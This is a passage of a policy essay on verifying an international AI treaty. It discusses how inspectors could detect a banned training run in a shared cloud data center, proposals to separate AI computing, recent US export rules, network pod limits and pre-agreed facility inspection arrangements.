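One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought Cankaya's goal of identifying every piece of AI work was too ambitious for now. The commenter preferred cheap, approximate warnings based on readings that cloud providers already collect. A result of "potentially training" would lead to an inspection. This would suit challenge inspections, which need only a suspicion. Another commenter objected that the scheme can't detect work in data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, and considers that a separate, mainly political problem.

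### At an unprepared site

Suppose the inspectors gain access to the invented building after 108 hours and find none of this equipment there. They could install taps on the suspect's network groups, but the taps would record only traffic from then on, and the suspect could have paused its run by then. Installing them could also interrupt other tenants' service unless the provider had a backup link.

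Attestation would be no better at showing what had run before. The suspect would have to restart any workload it had not started in confidential mode, and the signed report would describe only the new start. A zero-knowledge proof made at this stage could show that a model gave a certain answer, but not that the suspect had been training that model.

The inspectors could do more with the suspect's own files. They could ask it to commit at once to its saved models, training data and logs, so that it couldn't alter them during the visit. A treaty could require this as soon as the inspected state learns the location, before the inspectors arrive. Computers that both sides accept could then rerun a short part of the training, from one saved model to the next, and compare the results. Installing and checking those computers would take much of an 84-hour inspection, so it would help to have a set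 ready in each country.

A successful rerun would support the suspect's account without revealing its model to the inspectors. However, the suspect could still have hidden another run or falsified the files. Ruiloba Portilla lists several known attacks on this method, including synthetic data and malicious code. If the suspect refused to provide its files, the inspectors would have to go back to the provider's records, the power readings and interviews with staff.

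## Would it be simpler to keep large AI workloads out of shared halls?

Most of the difficulties in the hypothetical building arise because the suspect's racks stand among those of 39 other tenants. A treaty could forbid that arrangement, as Scher and Thiergart suggest in a short entry in their catalog of verification methods. Under their proposal, AI data centers would hold no other kind of computing and would not be located on sensitive military sites.

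The first rule would let inspectors and enforcers act on a whole building without affecting unrelated work. For example, a power reading for the whole site is of little use if non-AI work that draws a lot of power runs on the same supply. The second rule would make inspections easier to accept, because a team that came to count chips on a military base might learn other secrets there. Scher and Thiergart rate both rules as highly feasible, with one to two years needed. As in the rest of their report, they assume that the major powers badly want an agreement.

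### What a separate building would change

If the suspect had its own building, the smallest perimeter the chemical treaty's rules allow would contain only the suspect's machines. Inspectors would not need the provider's list to know which racks to examine, but they would still need evidence that the suspect had no machines elsewhere.

The building's power meter would also become useful. The suspect's 5% of the racks in the shared building may be too small a share for the meter to reveal training, but the suspect would use nearly all the power in a building of its own.

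Inspectors could also use blunter methods, such as cutting the building's network connection or sealing its doors, without taking a bank offline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would gather AI chips into declared and monitored facilities. It does not require those facilities to be far from cities, partly because a state could probably shut one down without much collateral damage. That is plausible for a building that holds only one AI company's machines, but not for one that also hosts a hospital's records.

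However, a rule against non-AI computing might remove fewer bystanders than it appears to. Every rack in the hypothetical building holds accelerators. The bank may use its chips to detect fraud and the drug company may use its chips to model proteins, which are both AI workloads. To exclude these customers, the rule would have to limit how many customers share a site or separate large users from small ones.

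Inspectors would also have to check that nobody was running a large AI job in the halls where the treaty forbade it. This would be easy if those halls contained no accelerators, because inspectors could confirm their absence by looking at the hardware. But if small AI customers stayed there, the halls would still hold thousands of accelerators, and a cheater could rent many of them under several names.

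### Secrets that would remain

Separating AI from other work would put AI companies closer together, and two AI companies in one building may have more to fear from an inspection than a bank does. Each has model weights and training methods that the other would like to see, and the requesting state might like to see them too.

Separation would not protect the users of AI models either. A hospital's question to a model goes to whichever building runs the model. A ministry's questions could likewise bring military secrets into a civilian building, even one far from any military base. A site used only for training would hold fewer such messages, but the operator could no longer switch chips between training and inference as demand changes.

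The draft treaty mentions the alternative of treating AI data centers as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. They might be better guarded as a result, but inspectors would be worse off, because the inspected state would gain the excuse for secrecy that Scher and Thiergart's second rule is meant to remove.

### How much AI computing already stands apart?

The largest AI sites are already fairly separate from the ordinary cloud. The research group Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The table combines Epoch AI's July 2026 figures for the five largest sites with its other reporting on who uses them.

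| Site | Owner | Main users | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

Three of the five sites have one main user each, and those three hold slightly more than half of the group's computing power. The other two have two users each, so inspecting either would put a second company's secrets at risk. At Colossus 2, the landlord competes with its tenant.

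Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives some idea of how much the leading developers depend on single-customer sites. At the end of 2025, xAI had roughly 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents in Colossus 1 and 2, before it agreed to rent space there to Anthropic. Anthropic had about 500,000 at New Carlisle, out of a total of probably more than a million. These figures cover all uses of the chips, so they don't give the share of frontier training that runs on single-customer sites. But they suggest that a developer planning a very large run would usually have a suitable site of its own, or one shared with a single other company.

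Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most AI computing power used less than half of the world's operational total at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. Estimates of how Google divides the rest are rough. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

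The size of the shared-cloud problem therefore depends on the treaty's limit. The suspect's 3,600 chips have about as much computing power as 9,000 H100s, or 0.6% of Colossus 2. Inspectors would seldom have to enter a building with forty tenants if only a giant site could break the limit, but they might have to do so often if a few thousand chips were enough. Scher and Thiergart expect a state cheating on a ban to spread the run over many smaller sites, and a shared cloud region would be a good place for some of them.

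### The costs of separation

The most obvious drawback is idle equipment. Suppose the invented building is full, and a new rule reserves one of its five halls for tenants with 10 racks or fewer. Those tenants have 180 racks, so 20 places in their 200-rack hall stand empty. The larger tenants have 820 racks but only 800 places, so 20 racks of their work must move to another building. The provider loses the use of 1,440 chips even though demand for computing hasn't fallen.

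A rule of one customer per hall would be far more wasteful. The suspect would have a hall to itself and leave 150 racks unused, unless the provider rebuilt the hall or stopped accepting customers of that size. Providers would strongly resist this in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year.

Existing customers would also need space elsewhere. Shah and Feldman report that data center vacancies have been close to zero for three years, so a provider clearing a hall might have to wait for a new building. Moving a hospital's systems could also cause the kind of outage that separation is supposed to prevent.

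It would be cheaper to apply the rule only to new buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. At that pace, chips installed before the rule would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two, which makes Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to two years look reasonable. But there would still be enough older chips for many banned runs.

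The effect on small AI developers depends on whether the rule requires AI-only buildings or only one customer per building. A university team that rents 200 chips for a weekend could rent them as easily in an AI-only building as in a mixed one, because it never visits either. Scher and Thiergart similarly note that gathering chips into fewer places concerns where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. A rule of one customer per building would shut the team out because it could never fill a building.

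It is still difficult to decide how large a customer must be before it has to move. A threshold of 100 chips would force universities and start-ups to move even though they could not carry out a banned run, while a threshold of 10,000 could let the suspect stay where it is. Scher and Thiergart warn that several blocks of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so the threshold would have to apply to the total number of chips a customer rents across all sites and providers.

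### The American rule on separate servers

The United States briefly had a rule requiring a much smaller separation. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced AI models. Data center companies could apply for a status that let them receive chips more easily, in return for meeting a list of conditions. One condition was that they store such weights on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations".

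This condition was meant to prevent theft and would have helped inspectors only a little. It applied to the devices that stored the weights, not to the hall, so a compliant server could have stood next to one used by a bank. Other conditions would have been more useful for a treaty. Companies had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to the weights, and they had to report twice a year how many advanced chips they had at each facility.

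The condition never took effect in practice. BIS (2025) gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of Congress, found that the rule was still formally in force. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on November 19, 2026.

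The new rule has no equivalent condition but may still lead to some separation. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves those customers from the rest.

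The rule also shows that a government can write a size threshold into law. BIS set it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. That is about 760 H100s, or 300 of the chips in the invented building, enough to fill just over four racks. The count covers both single and linked data centers, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. A treaty could count the same way, though it would probably need a higher threshold.

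### Halls, network sections and site agreements

A treaty could get much of the benefit without requiring separate buildings. A provider could put its large AI customers in one hall with its own power meter and network connection. They would still share the building's cooling and guards with other customers. The provider could declare the hall as the perimeter in advance, as suggested earlier.

Separate network sections could help with the small AI customers who stay in shared halls. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod (perhaps 400 gigabits per second) and a very slow one to the outside (perhaps one megabit per second). Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the network equipment and leaving cameras to record it, without learning what the chips were computing.

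The method works because training moves far more data between chips than answering questions does. Suppose several pods tried to train a model with 405 billion parameters together. After each step, each pod would have to send the others an adjustment for every parameter. At 16 bits per adjustment, this would take about 16 seconds over the fast connection and 75 days over the slow one. Even if a cheater compressed each adjustment to a single bit, sending them over the slow connection would take nearly five days, and a large run has many thousands of steps. The slow connection could still carry tens of thousands of words of text per second. Newer training methods exchange data less often, so the limit would need regular review.

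A small developer could train on one pod, and nobody could secretly combine a hundred of them into a large run. But the limit would not suit a service that produces video, and loading a large model over the slow connection would take months. Scher and Thiergart would allow a switch to the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. They also suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radio links. A state that decided to leave the treaty could replace the network equipment fairly quickly, so the limits would deter secret cheating much better than open defiance.

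The cheapest option may be to leave the tenants where they are and agree on the inspection beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention already uses facility agreements for routine inspections at some declared sites. For a cloud building, such an agreement could settle these points:

- the route from the entrance to each hall, and what the provider may cover along it
- where inspectors may attach meters or network taps, and which backup links keep other tenants connected
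- which records the provider copies and seals when a request arrives
- who handles the equipment, and what happens if a server fails during the visit

With these points settled, inspectors could spend the first day examining racks instead of negotiating. The provider could also rehearse the visit and find out whether a planned tap would cut off the hospital's service.

The agreement would need an accurate plan of the building. Baker and colleagues point to design information verification, in which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check a nuclear facility against its declared design. Similar checks on data centers could help ensure that the builder had not included a hidden room for undeclared chips. Inspectors would ideally start during construction, while the cable routes are still visible. They would have to return after major changes, because providers replace equipment much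 more often than they alter the building.

A cheater could also use a detailed agreement to predict the inspection. If the route always passed through halls B and D, they would rent racks in hall C. The agreement should fix the methods but let inspectors choose the racks on the day. It should also let them leave the agreed route when they find something unexplained, such as a power cable that isn't on the plan.
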